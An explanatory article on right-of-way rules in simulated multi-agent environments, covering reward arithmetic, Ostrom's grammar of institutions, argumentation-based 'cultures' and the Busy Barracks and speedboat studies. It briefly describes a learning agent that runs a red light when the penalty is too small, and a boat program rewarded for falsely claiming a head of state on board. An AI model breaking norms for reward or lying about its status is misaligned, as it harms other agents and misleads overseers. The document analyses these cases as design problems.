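# Right-of-way and priority rules in reinforcement learning environments

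## Norms, right of way and learning agents

Right-of-way rules settle who goes first when two agents need the same space at the same time. Road traffic codes and the rules for ships at sea contain many of them. Researchers studying artificial agents write such rules into simulated environments and count how often the agents follow them. The environments range from small grids to driving and boat simulators. Many of the agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards that follow.

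### A junction as a learning problem

Two vehicles approach a junction on crossing roads, one with a green light and the other with a red, and will collide if neither brakes. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) uses a case like this to explain how agents can resolve a conflict over space by appealing to written rules.

Suppose a learning program drives vehicle B. The state at each moment consists of the position and speed of both vehicles, the colour of the lights, and whether either vehicle is on emergency duty. An action is anything the program can choose at a time step, such as driving on or waiting. After each step, the program receives a numerical reward. Its policy maps states to actions, and the program learns by changing this policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one complete run, for instance from when the vehicles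 approach until B reaches the far side or the time runs out.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The program maximises a discounted sum,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward after the first step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let B earn 10 points on reaching the far side and nothing otherwise. If B drives straight on, it arrives on the second step and the sum is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If B waits two steps for A to pass, it arrives on the fourth step and the sum is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Provided that A brakes in time, the best policy for B is to run the red light. Nothing in the reward refers to the light at all.

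### Norms and two kinds of priority

The example lacks a norm, which is a standard that classes behaviour as permitted, required or forbidden, and that an agent is physically able to break. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) points out that a constraint nobody can violate is more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a newcomer must work out a hidden norm, defines a norm more narrowly, as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions, which are penalties or public signals of disapproval that follow a violation. The wider definition is more convenient for comparing environments, because some of them count violations without punishing any. A rule set is the full list of norms in force in an environment, with their conditions and exceptions. Compliance means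 acting without violating those norms, whatever the agent's reason.

An agent has right of way when it is entitled to proceed and another must yield. At the junction, A has right of way by default. Raymond and colleagues note that most highway codes forbid vehicles to cross the stop line on red but exempt emergency vehicles. A must therefore give way if B is an ambulance on duty, whereas a delivery van that crosses on red is at fault.

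This case contains two orderings. Priority between agents determines which vehicle goes first, and priority between norms determines which of two conflicting norms prevails. At the junction, the exception prevails over the ban. Replacing the ambulance with a van changes the order of the vehicles but not the order of the norms. If the ambulance stays but the ban prevails over the exception, the ambulance has to wait. A learner can therefore fail by misidentifying the other vehicle or by applying the wrong norm to a vehicle it has identified correctly. Both mistakes may produce the same bad move, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to vary the vehicles and the norms separately.

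### The form of a give-way rule

In political science, Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995) proposed a general syntax for such rules that breaks institutional statements into components. Ostrom (2005) revised it, and the full form has five parts. In one of Ostrom's examples, all villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner of the livestock pays a fine. The example names no conditions, so by default the rule holds at all times and in all places that it covers. Likewise, a statement that names no particular people applies to every member of the group.

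A give-way rule for the junction fits the same form:

| Component | What it specifies | Give-way rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who the statement applies to | Any vehicle without emergency status |
| Deontic | May, must or must not | must |
| Aim | The act or outcome | stop short of the junction |
| Conditions | When and where | when an emergency vehicle is about to enter from a crossing road, |
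| Or else | The consequence of a violation | or else lose 2 points. |

In Crawford and Ostrom's syntax, only a statement with an "or else" is a rule. A statement with a "must" or "may" but no "or else" is a norm, and one with neither is a shared strategy. By this standard, the norms in NormGym that carry sanctions would be rules. The difference in vocabulary matters little as long as it is clear whether a penalty is attached.

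*A Grammar of Institutions* dealt with people, but *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, adopts its syntax because that syntax describes external constraints on behaviour rather than internal thought processes. The give-way rule in the table can therefore apply unchanged to a hand-written program, a policy learned through reinforcement learning or a language model, so the grammar is useful for comparing very different systems.

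The rule "An emergency vehicle may cross on red" only lifts a ban. Drawing on the economist John R. Commons, Ostrom argues that a permission becomes a right only when another rule gives somebody a duty to respect it. Her example is the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which gave the United States the duty of ensuring that African Americans were permitted to vote. Right of way also requires both a permission and a duty. If a designer wrote only the permission, the ambulance could cross on red, A could drive on at green, and the two could collide without either having broken a norm. The rule in the table adds the duty to respect the ambulance's permission.

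### Blocking, penalising and recording

A written rule has no effect on a simulated vehicle until the designer implements it in the environment. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre define the general problem as how to make agents comply with a set of norms. To implement a ban on crossing at red, the designer can block the move, penalise it or merely record it.

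Blocking, also called regimentation, makes the violation impossible. For example, the simulator ignores any command to drive on while the light is red. In the formal terms of *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), regimentation removes some of the paths the system could take from state to state. Outside a simulator, blocking is often unavailable. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a library, where no mechanism can force a borrower to return a book within two weeks. Inside a simulator the designer writes the physics, so this difficulty largely disappears, but exceptions remain a problem. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Similarly, a barrier at the red light would stop an ambulance unless the designer had anticipated this and programmed the barrier to open.

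Penalising leaves the move available and attaches a cost to it. Li and colleagues write the reward as

R = R_task − λω,

where R_task is the reward for the agent's own task, ω is 1 if the agent has just broken the norm and 0 if it has not, and λ is the size of the penalty. Ostrom represents human norms in nearly the same way, by subtracting from a person's material payoff a term for the guilt or shame of breaking a prescription. She stresses that the size of this term decides everything. In her Snatch Game, one household can seize goods that another has put out for exchange, and a norm against snatching changes the outcome only if breaking it costs more than the five units to be gained.

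The same arithmetic applies to the learning program at the junction. Running the light is worth 9 points and waiting is worth 7.29, so a penalty on the first step must exceed 1.71 to make waiting the better choice. A penalty of 1 still leaves 8 points for running the light, while a penalty of 2 leaves 7. A program that runs the light under the smaller penalty has solved its learning problem correctly, because the designer set the penalty too low.

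Recording allows the move without penalty and logs the violation. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring observable behaviour from assessing a violation and from responding to it, which makes a log without penalties possible. A program that learns from the task reward alone has no incentive to comply in such an environment, so recording suits agents that have learned the rule another way, such as through written instructions or earlier training with penalties.

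An environment can test whether an agent follows norms only if it penalises or records violations instead of blocking them. If it blocks them, every agent has zero violations, including one that picks its actions at random. Ostrom argues that prescriptions in any institution can influence behaviour only if it is physically possible both to do the act and not to do it. NormGym meets this condition. Walls in its grid stop an agent, but a move that breaks the norm goes through and puts a red X on the offender for one time step. A newcomer therefore cannot discover what is forbidden just by finding out which moves work.

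One borderline case, described by Grossi and colleagues, is a system that lets an action happen and undoes it if a later check fails, as when a database rolls back an update. A simulator could do the same with a vehicle that crosses on red. The experimenter could then count attempted violations, although the agent would never keep what it gained from them.

### Why researchers use explicit rule sets

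An explicit rule set determines who must yield in every encounter, so experimenters can score moves without a panel of judges. In Busy Barracks, a computer game built by Raymond and colleagues, a human player crosses a grid among eight program-controlled agents. The player receives a sheet of rules that refer to the agents' properties, such as rank. In NormGym, Li and colleagues could compute violations directly, but they also asked the newcomer to state in words what it believed the norm to be. Grading those statements took more work, because they needed a language model as judge and then 30 human raters to check its judgments.

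Explicit rules also let the designer change the difficulty of the norms without changing the task. The simplest rule set in Busy Barracks has two rules: the agent of higher rank has right of way, but an agent with a task has right of way over an agent without one, regardless of rank. The other versions have four rules about four properties, and nine rules about six. The researchers write each rule set as arguments, record which argument defeats which, and call the result a culture. The map and the agents' behaviour are the same in all versions. In each version, exactly four of the eight agents have right of way over the player, so a player who yielded to everybody would be right for half of them. The control is imperfect because different people played each version and may have differed in skill. Experiments with learning programs can avoid this problem by training the same algorithm on every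 rule set.

A further advantage is that success at the task can be counted apart from compliance. A single score tends to mix them. Players of Busy Barracks start with 50 units of fuel and lose one for every move or wait, five for every collision and one for every ten seconds that pass. Five missing units may mean a collision or merely a detour, so Raymond and colleagues counted collisions separately as well. The separation is sharper in NormGym, where joint success requires an agent to complete its whole task with no violations. Li and colleagues ran a planning program that had no access to the norm, in test episodes built so that the shortest path always broke it. The planner completed 100% of its tasks and had a joint success rate of 0%. Judged by the task alone, it would have looked flawless. (A high joint score, for its part, leaves open why an agent complied.)

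Many kinds of norm would provide these advantages, but right of way has the further merit that an agent's duty depends on the other agent. The same move on the same square is permitted when one agent approaches and forbidden when another does, so an agent cannot rely on a fixed habit of going first and has to take account of which agent it has met. By contrast, under a ban on entering a marked zone, which is one of the norms in NormGym, whether a move is permitted depends only on the square the agent enters. An agent can comply with that ban by memorising the map or standing still.

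One side must also give something up. At the junction, B loses 1.71 points by waiting, before any penalty, so its task alone would not lead it to yield. A ban that never conflicted with the agent's task would provide no such evidence that the norm affects its behaviour. However, an agent can also yield too often. In Busy Barracks, a wrong decision by the player leads either to a collision or to a needless diversion in which both sides try to make way. An agent that always yields breaks no norm, because right of way allows it to proceed but does not require it to, so its excess caution appears only as lost time in the task results.

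## How a right-of-way rule set is written

To tell a needless yield from a required one, an environment must determine who had right of way in each encounter. A program can do this only after somebody converts the English rules into a form it can evaluate. In Raymond and colleagues' method, the designer lists the properties that the rules refer to, turns each rule into an argument with a test attached, and records which arguments defeat which. Every agent in the environment shares the resulting culture, which covers only the rules for settling disputes.

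### Properties, arguments and tests

The two-rule sheet from Busy Barracks gives a "tasked" agent, one with a task, right of way over an untasked agent regardless of rank. In all other cases, the agent of higher rank has right of way.

The sheet refers to two properties of an agent, its rank (a number) and its tasked status (yes or no). No other property can affect a dispute, so the program treats two agents with the same rank and status alike.

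The designer then writes three arguments:

- μ: "I should have right of way."
- a: "My rank is higher than yours."
- b: "I am tasked and you are not."

The argument μ is the motion, the claim that opens a dispute. Arguments a and b come from the conditional clauses on the sheet, and each has a verifier function, a test that returns true or false for a given agent in a given situation. If x is the agent that wants to use the argument and y is its adversary, the tests are:

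f_a(x, y) = true if rank(x) > rank(y), and false otherwise;

f_b(x, y) = true if x is tasked and y is not, and false otherwise.

An agent may use an argument only if that argument's verifier function returns true. The verifier function for the motion, which is the claim to right of way, always returns true, so any agent may make that claim, however weak its case.

Raymond and colleagues require a verifier function to return an answer in a finite number of steps. Comparing two ranks easily qualifies. A rule that favours whichever agent faces the longer detour would also qualify, although the program would have to plan two routes to check it. A rule that favours the more courteous driver would not qualify until somebody defined courtesy using data that the simulator records. The method therefore suits norms that depend on recorded facts, and most of the work of applying it to a vaguer norm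 would be writing the test.

A verifier function also relies on what the agent knows, which may be wrong. An agent with an outdated record of its own rank could win a dispute with a false argument. *Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia et al., 2021) drops the original method's assumption of complete information about every agent.

### Attacks between arguments

For the last step, Raymond and colleagues use an argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a set of attacks between them. An attack (b, a) means that argument b defeats argument a. The framework records which arguments defeat which, but not their content. A culture, C = (A, R, K), adds a set of motions K. It also includes a verifier function for each argument.

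For the two-rule sheet, Raymond and colleagues define

A = {μ, a, b}, K = {μ}, R = {(a, μ), (b, μ), (b, a)}.

The attacks on μ let either rule defeat a bare claim to right of way. The attack (b, a) encodes the phrase "regardless of rank". It sets the priority between the two norms and makes the rank rule defeasible, meaning that a stronger rule or an exception can override it.

The researchers use an ambulance and a fire truck to show how the direction of such a link determines priority. The motion is again "I have right of way". Argument α is "I am an ambulance" and argument β is "I am a fire rescue truck". Both attack the motion. If α also attacks β, ambulances go before fire trucks. If β attacks α instead, fire trucks go before ambulances. The two versions have the same arguments and tests, but they are different cultures because the link is reversed.

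In both cultures, an ordinary car has to give way to ambulances and fire trucks, so watching cars meet emergency vehicles can't show which culture is in force. Only a meeting between an ambulance and a fire truck can, so an experimenter testing whether an agent has the right order of norms must include one.

Because a framework does not depend on content, the same pattern of links can represent different disputes. In *Agree to Disagree*, Raymond and colleagues apply the pattern from the two-rule sheet to two passengers who want the same priority seat. Being older defeats a bare request for the seat, and having a more serious health condition defeats both the request and the argument from age. The paper's larger rule set for boats lists each property alongside the properties it defeats.

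### The dialogue that settles a dispute

When two agents want the same space, the program runs a short exchange of arguments between them. The side that opens it is the proponent and the other is the opponent. The rules, which Raymond and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Jakobovits and Vermeir, are as follows:

1. The proponent opens with the motion, and the two sides then take turns.
2. Each new argument must attack the one that the adversary has just used.
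3. The verifier function must return true for the agent that uses the argument.
4. No side may repeat a move, use an argument that attacks itself, or use one that an earlier argument in the dialogue already attacks.

When one side has no permitted move left, the other side wins and goes first. If the culture has a finite number of arguments, this must happen eventually, because nobody can repeat a move. Busy Barracks calculates the exchange in the background, so players never see it.

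Dung's framework determines which arguments stand without using turns. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. A conflict-free set is admissible if its members counterattack every argument that attacks any of them. This method gives the wrong answer when applied directly to the two-rule sheet. Suppose a tasked agent claims right of way over an untasked agent of higher rank. The agent's best reason for going first, b, must defend its motion μ against a. But b also attacks μ, so the set {μ, b} is not conflict-free.

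The dialogue avoids this problem because an argument only has to defeat the adversary's last move. In *Agree to Disagree*, Raymond and colleagues also deal with it inside the framework by giving each argument separate versions for the two sides.

### The rank-and-task dispute

Suppose that agent 1 has rank 2 and is tasked, while agent 2 has rank 4 and is not. The verifier functions give these results:

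| Argument | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a: "My rank is higher than yours." | False | True |
| b: "I am tasked and you are not." | True | False |

If agent 1 asks first, it opens with μ. Agent 2 replies with a, because it has the higher rank. Agent 1 replies with b, which attacks a. Nothing in the culture attacks b, so agent 2 has no reply and agent 1 goes first.

If agent 2 asks first, agent 1 immediately answers the motion with b. Agent 2 still has argument a, but a does not attack b, so agent 1 goes first again.

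Suppose the designer replaces the attack (b, a) with (a, b), so that rank prevails over tasks. When agent 1 asks, agent 2 replies with a. Agent 1 can no longer respond with b, because b no longer attacks a, so agent 2 goes first. When agent 2 asks, agent 1 replies with b, but agent 2 defeats b with a and goes first. Reversing the priority between the norms has reversed the priority between the agents, although the agents' properties are unchanged.

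If the designer leaves out the link between a and b, whichever agent asks first loses. Agent 2 can defeat agent 1's motion with a, agent 1 can defeat agent 2's motion with b, and neither can answer the other's argument. Including both links, so that a and b attack each other, has the same effect, because the fourth rule of the dialogue bars an argument that an earlier one already attacks. The designer has to choose a single direction for the attack if the result is not to depend on who asks first.

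With the original link, the culture amounts to a simple sorting procedure. The program compares the agents' tasked status first, and compares rank only if both are tasked or both are untasked. With the link reversed, it compares rank first and uses tasked status to break ties.

### Ties and missing links

Neither version has a rule for agents that are equal in both rank and task status. Suppose both are tasked and have rank 3. Argument a requires a strictly higher rank, and argument b requires an untasked adversary, so both tests return false for both agents. The agent that asks first puts forward μ and goes first because the other has no reply.

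The conversion has added a rule, "first to ask goes first", that is not in the English sheet. A careful reader of the sheet would instead find that neither condition holds, conclude that neither agent has right of way, and probably yield, so two careful readers could wait for each other indefinitely.

If f_a also returned true when the two ranks were equal, the rule for ties would reverse. The agent receiving the request could answer it with a, and the agent that asked would lose. This already happens when two ambulances meet under the emergency-vehicle culture. "I am an ambulance" is true of both, so the opponent can defeat the motion and the proponent has no answer. *Agree to Disagree* describes the proponent as the side that wants to change the status quo. On that reading, a tie between ambulances preserves the status quo, while a tie between equal ranks in Busy Barracks changes it. Either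 default could be reasonable. A designer who wants neither can add a weaker argument that never produces a tie, such as having the lower registration number.

Larger rule sets can contain gaps that are harder to spot. In Busy Barracks, the program picks at random among the arguments an agent can truthfully use. With the two-rule sheet, this choice never affects the winner. Suppose the designer adds an argument c, "I am carrying a casualty", lets it attack the motion, and forgets to link it to b. Agent 1 is tasked and asks for right of way. Agent 2 is untasked, has a higher rank and is carrying a casualty. If the program picks a for agent 2, agent 1 defeats it with b and goes first. If the program picks c, agent 1 has no answer and agent 2 goes first, so the same two agents could meet twice at the same spot and get different results.

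To rule this out, the designer has to consider how the rules in every pair relate. Four rules make 6 pairs, and nine make 36. Some pairs need no link because the two rules can never favour opposite sides, but the designer has to check that too. Raymond and colleagues count it as an advantage of cultures that a designer can change the agents' behaviour by adding or removing a single argument or attack, without rewriting one large program. This makes corrections easy, but adding a tenth rule still adds nine pairs to check.

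### The Busy Barracks study

Raymond and colleagues used the game to test people. The artificial agents followed the rules by design, because the program ran the dialogue and each agent acted on the result. Their compliance is therefore not an experimental finding. Raymond and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour in these conflicts as "entirely dictated" by the culture and see no difficulty in making software follow explicit rules. These agents did not learn from rewards, although later work used cultures to train agents that do.

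The player and the agents move in lockstep, each heading for its own destination. Two of them conflict when they are about to enter the same square at the same time or swap squares. An agent that should yield to the player reroutes automatically, while one with right of way keeps to its path and leaves the player to give way. The player can see the other agents' properties and planned routes, but has to apply the rule sheet without help. The score is the fuel left at the end.

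With these fuel penalties, neither fuel use nor the number of collisions can show by itself that a player has understood the rules. Suppose a player meets all eight agents once, and a single wait is enough to clear each conflict. A player who applies the rules perfectly yields to the four agents with right of way and uses 4 units of fuel on waiting. One who always waits uses 8, and one who never waits loses 20 in collisions, at five units each. Always waiting therefore uses only 4 units more than applying the rules perfectly, and it also avoids every collision.

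The 35 participants were students and staff at the researchers' university, aged 20 to 39. Eleven used the two-rule sheet, twelve the four-rule sheet and twelve the nine-rule sheet. They did not know that other versions existed. Each participant played two rounds with the same rule set, one with on-screen hints and one without, and the researchers alternated the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

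The program generated hints from each dialogue's record. Each hint paired the winning argument with one of the losing arguments, which Raymond and colleagues call a contrastive explanation. In the dispute between agents 1 and 2, if agent 1 asked first, the hint would pair agent 1's task with agent 2's higher rank. Players without hints had the same sheet and could see the same properties, so a hint added no new facts and only spared players from doing the reasoning themselves.

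The main measure was how much each player's score changed from the round without hints to the round with them. The change differed between the rule sets (p = 0.003, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the rule set had no effect). Players with nine rules gained more than players with two (p = 0.0004) or four (p = 0.015). The two-rule and four-rule groups did not differ significantly.

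The researchers compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every player in one group with every player in the other and counts who did better. In about 91% of the 132 pairs, the nine-rule player gained more from the hints than the two-rule player.

Hints also reduced collisions more in the nine-rule group than in the two-rule group (p = 0.002) or the four-rule group (p = 0.008). The evidence on time is weaker. The three groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.16), although a separate comparison of the nine-rule and two-rule groups favoured the nine-rule group (p = 0.04).

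All these tests compare one group's gain with another's, so they don't show whether hints helped or hurt within a group. Raymond and colleagues also compared the rounds within each group. Scores were higher with hints than without in the nine-rule group (p = 0.019) but lower with hints in the two-rule group (p = 0.03).

The harm in the two-rule group is much less certain than the overall pattern. It was not among the three hypotheses the researchers set out to test, and they used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.04 for the nine-rule group and 0.06 for the two-rule group, putting the latter above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also analyzed the two rounds as if different people had played them. Comparing each player's results across the two rounds would have made better use of the small sample.

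Players' comments afterwards fit the scores. Nine of the twelve people with nine rules called the hints very useful and relied mainly on them to choose their moves. In the four-rule group, five used the hints to check their own reasoning and four found them useless, as did six of the eleven people with two rules. A player who follows a hint can make the right move without working out which of the nine rules applies, so better scores with hints are evidence that people can act on good advice, but only weak evidence that they have mastered the rules.

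Guerdan, Raymond and Gunes (2021), in *Toward Affective XAI*, describe the results less cautiously. They report that hints raised scores and reduced collisions in the nine-rule version, but lowered scores and increased collisions in the two-rule version. They reused data from the same sessions, so this is not a replication. They suggest that hints may interfere with players' goals when the rules are easy. They also analysed video of 25 players' faces and found that signs such as a lowered brow were more pronounced when people failed to use the hints effectively. That finding is tentative because their expression-reading software tools often gave conflicting results.

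*Explanations for Autonomous Agents* (2022), a Cambridge doctoral thesis that includes this line of work, concludes that a system's complexity partly determines whether explanations help people. The study supports this for sets of two to nine rules, but it cannot show which part of the complexity matters. The versions with more rules also had more properties, so players had to remember more rules and compare more facts about each agent. Testing nine rules about only two or three properties would help separate these effects.

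## Settling priority when agents hide information

Every agent in Busy Barracks has full information about the others' ranks and tasks. Crews at sea often have less. A skipper may see that an approaching boat is military, but not that it has a prime minister on board. In *Agree to Disagree*, Raymond and colleagues extend cultures to this situation and test the result in a simulation of speedboats. The boats start with no information about one another and have to disclose some of their own properties to claim right of way.

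### The boats and their rule set

The simulator models a stretch of open water 20 km long and 2 km wide. Eight boats start in the west and eight in the east, all close to the centre line. Each heads straight for the far side at up to 30 metres per second and has to turn only when it encounters another boat.

The researchers designed a rule set for these encounters that is separate from the marine collision regulations. It refers to thirteen properties, and the table lists the motion and seven of them.

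| No. | Property | Cost | Values, from least to most important | Defeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motion (the request to pass) | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | Vehicle age | 4 | new, used, worn, old, vintage | 0 |
| 3 | Category | 0 | civilian, corporate, police, coast guard, military | 0 to 2 |
| 4 | Tasked status | 3 | at ease, returning, tasked | 0 to 3 |
| 8 | Military rank | 8 | no rank, then eight ranks from officer to admiral | 3, 5, 6, 7 |
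| 11 | Undercover operations | 20 | no spy, spy | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 |
| 12 | Emergency | 10 | none, mechanical, sick passenger, fire | 0 to 11 |
| 13 | Head of government or state on board | 16 | none, prime minister, head of state | 0 to 12 |

The cost of disclosing a value for that property is the same for every boat. Because the values have an order, the program can compare any two boats on any property. The last column lists the attacks. The missing numbers correspond to vehicle cost, payload type, nature of the task, VIP on board, diplomatic credentials and sensitive payload. The thirteen properties form 78 pairs, and the designers linked 63 of them.

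Suppose that a tasked civilian boat asks to pass an at-ease military boat carrying a general. The boats match in every other respect, and for now each has full information about the other. The dispute runs as follows:

1. The civilian boat opens with the motion.
2. The military boat replies with its category, which defeats the motion.
3. The civilian boat replies with its tasked status, which defeats category.
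4. The military boat's only other advantage is rank. Rank does not attack tasked status, so the military boat has no reply and the civilian boat goes first.

If the military boat asks instead, the civilian boat answers immediately with its tasked status and again goes first.

Higher rank does not guarantee priority in this rule set. Rank can rebut an argument from category or payload, but it does not attack the motion either. For example, if two military boats differ only in that one carries a general and the other a lieutenant, and the lieutenant's boat asks to pass, the general's boat has no permitted reply and must give way. The nature of the task and undercover operations have the same limitation.

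### Hypotheses, facts and budgets

The verifier functions no longer work as before once the boats' properties are hidden. Checking which boat ranks higher requires both ranks, and each boat has only its own. Raymond and colleagues explain their solution with the dispute over the priority seat, in which the two passengers, Belle and Cadence, do not know each other's age or health.

Cadence asks for the seat. Belle replies that she may be older than Cadence and adds that she is 60. This is a hypothesis, and anyone who raises one must disclose their own value, because otherwise the two could exchange unsupported hypotheses forever. Cadence now knows both ages. If she is older, she can disclose her age and refute Belle with a verified fact. She can also keep her age private and raise a hypothesis about her health, which requires her to disclose her condition instead.

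Each argument in the original culture becomes four: a hypothesis and a verified fact for each side, so that two reasons supporting the same person never attack each other. If Belle and Cadence are the same age, Belle's hypothesis stands unless Cadence can raise a stronger property.

Each agent also has a privacy budget, and it may not use an argument that would take its total use over that budget. In the main boat trials, the budget was 60 for the two boats together, or 30 each. Disclosing all thirteen properties would use 123. A boat with both an undercover operation (20) and diplomatic credentials (12) could not disclose both in the same dispute.

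An agent can now lose in two ways. It may run out of arguments, which leaves it no grounds for objecting to the result. Or it may still have a valid reply but concede without being refuted, because the reply would reveal too much information. The paper's title refers to this second case.

### Wrong outcomes and outcomes that look wrong

Suppose the civilian boat with a task has a budget of only 2. It asks to pass, and the military boat replies with its category, which costs nothing to disclose. The civilian boat could win by disclosing its tasked status, but that costs 3, so it has to give way, although it would have gone first under full information.

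Now suppose the military boat also has an undisclosed fire on board. The exchange is the same, but this time the right boat wins, because an emergency defeats tasked status. The civilian boat doesn't know about the fire, so judged by the information it has, the outcome is as wrong as before.

The researchers define a separate measure for each kind of error. Let φ be the actual winner of a dispute, ω the winner under full information, and ωₚ the winner as judged by one agent from its own properties and whatever the other has disclosed. Then:

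objective loss = 0 if φ = ω, and 1 otherwise;

subjective loss = 0 if φ = ωₚ, and 1 otherwise.

The civilian boat's defeat scores 1 on the subjective measure with or without the fire, but the fire lowers its objective score from 1 to 0. An observer who saw only the exchange and the manoeuvre could not tell the two cases apart, so the environment has to record the hidden properties to score each case.

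The opposite combination is also possible. Raymond and colleagues give the example of a boat that accepts that another has right of way but turns so late that it forces the other boat off course, preventing it from using that right.

If the budgets are large enough for both sides to disclose everything, both losses fall to zero. The researchers prove this assuming that the procedure picks the right winner when it has full information and that every agent accepts that answer. The result follows almost directly from the definitions and does not establish how quickly the losses fall as budgets grow.

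### The activation radius

In the boat simulation, privacy also costs time, because a crew needs clearance before it can disclose sensitive information. Two boats begin their dispute when they come within 1000 m of each other. The loser starts to avoid the winner at a distance called the activation radius:

r_act = r_max − (z / 2g)(r_max − r_crit).

Here r_max is 1000 m, r_crit is a critical distance of 100 m, g is the budget of each boat, and z is the amount the two boats have spent between them. With a joint budget of 60 and a total cost of 20,

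r_act = 1000 − (20/60) × 900 = 700 m.

Two boats that meet head-on at full speed close the gap at 60 metres per second, so at 700 m they are a little under 12 seconds from a collision. The dispute between the civilian and military boats uses only 3 of the 60 units available, even if they fully disclose the two properties they use, so the loser would start to turn at 955 m. A pair that used all 60 units would have 100 m left, or less than two seconds. Inside 100 m the winner has to swerve too, even though it has right of way.

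### Choosing what to disclose

A boat often has several permitted replies and has to choose one without information about what the adversary could answer. The researchers compared four ways of choosing:

- *random*: any permitted argument, with equal probability;
- *minimum cost*: the cheapest one;
- *offensive*: the one that attacks the most other arguments;
- *defensive*: the one that the fewest other arguments attack.

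They first tried these on random cultures, with no boats. Each trial had 50 agents, 50 arguments including the motion, and about 400 attacks, so roughly a third of the pairs of arguments were linked. Using an argument took between 1 and 20 units of the budget, which ranged from 0 to 59. They ran 1,900 trials, each with new agents and a new culture.

With budgets near zero, all four methods did badly because the agents could hardly say anything. As budgets grew, subjective loss fell to zero for all of them. At a given budget, the defensive method had the lowest subjective and objective losses. In a further test of about 10 million dialogues without budgets, it also finished disputes at the lowest cost. Raymond and colleagues had expected this, since an argument that few others attack is more likely to end the dispute.

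Objective loss stayed above zero at every budget. Raymond and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they calculated the right answer, which lets a request succeed only if every argument against it is defeated. When each side has a reason that the other cannot defeat, neither has fixed priority and whoever asks loses, as with the missing link in the two-rule sheet.

The scoring adds to the effect. It compares two charts of who goes before whom, and a pair with no fixed order in either chart still adds a third of a point, so even a method that got every such pair right would score above zero. The scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the four methods levelled off at different values. The choice of argument must still have affected some winners after privacy had stopped mattering, as one would expect when two-thirds of the pairs have no link and an agent cannot go back to try another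 reply.

The boat trials used the single rule set described above, which links about four-fifths of the pairs. The researchers ran 100 trials of 16 boats for each method, and all the boats in a trial used the same method. The offensive and defensive methods did about equally well and almost eliminated subjective unfairness. Boats using these methods also had the smoothest rides, with less sideways acceleration, turning and jerk. Random choice came third.

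Minimum cost came last on nearly every comparison. In a separate test without budgets, it even gave up the most privacy, which it was supposed to save. Stronger arguments in this rule set tend to give up more privacy, so a boat that starts with a less revealing one is likely to be defeated and have to reveal another. A boat carrying a head of state could end any dispute at the first opportunity by disclosing that fact, which uses 16 units of privacy, because no argument defeats it. In the boat trials, minimum cost did not outperform random choice, which contradicts the statement in Raymond and colleagues' discussion that any informed method does.

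One reason for caution about the boat results is that the measure of objective unfairness mixes wrong decisions with late ones. It is the distance between a boat's actual path and the path it would have taken if everyone had full information at no cost. That distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a dog follow one path while its owner follows the other. On the ideal path, the boat that loses the priority dispute starts to turn at 1000 m, so a boat that reaches the right decision only at 700 m also departs from the ideal.

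The statistical tests also treat the 1,600 boats for each method as independent observations. But boats in the same trial push one another off course, and Raymond and colleagues acknowledge that such effects can cascade. The tests therefore overstate the precision of the results. The ranking is still plausible, because it agrees with the spending test and there is a clear reason for minimum cost to fail.

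### Learners that cannot see status

None of these boats learns. The researchers fixed in advance how the boats choose arguments, and a boat that loses a dispute always gives way, even when the outcome looks wrong from its perspective. Their code is public, so someone could replace the fixed programs with learning ones, but hidden properties would change what such a program could learn.

Suppose a learning boat loses 1.71 points whenever it gives way, the same as the vehicle that waits at the junction, and 5 points whenever it fails to give way to a boat with right of way. If it cannot tell, by looking or asking, which boats have right of way, its best policy is to yield when the probability that the other boat has it exceeds 1.71/5, or about 34%. It will therefore yield to every boat if 40% of them have right of way, but to none if 30% do, breaking the norm in 30% of its encounters. Even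 if the boat knows the rules perfectly in both cases, its violation count will reflect only the mix of traffic.

An experimenter could let the learner ask and answer questions, with a penalty for doing so, as the speedboats do, and score each decision against both the full information and the information disclosed. A decision that is wrong only under full information suggests that the learner lacked facts. If it is wrong under both, the learner may have failed to apply the rules, or the penalty for not yielding may have been too small.

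The simulation assumes that boats do not lie when they communicate. The procedure "verifies" a fact by comparing one boat's value with the value the other boat has disclosed, but it never checks whether the disclosure is true. A program that earned reward for going first would therefore have an incentive to claim falsely that it had a head of state on board. To train honest programs, a designer would need to add inspections or a penalty for false claims that outweighed the gain.

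Later studies address parts of this problem. In *XP-MARL* (2024), vehicles learn to assign priorities, so their order comes from training rather than from a hidden property that entitles some of them to go first. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (2024) involves no learning, but it is relevant to how much agents need to disclose. In one of its protocols, a vehicle at the front of its lane broadcasts only its lane and intended move. The others use these messages to work out which moves higher-priority vehicles might make, which lets many more vehicles proceed at a crowded junction.

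In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025), two simulated vehicles cross an intersection with no information about each other's aggressiveness, which is a number in each vehicle's cost function. When each vehicle's program inferred the other's objectives, 4 of 300 runs ended in a collision, 66% fewer than with the baseline method. Signals of intent improved the estimates further. The results suggest that an agent can learn useful information about a hidden trait during an encounter, but being aggressive doesn't give a vehicle right of way. A program that always yielded to aggressive vehicles might avoid most collisions while ignoring the rules about who should go first.

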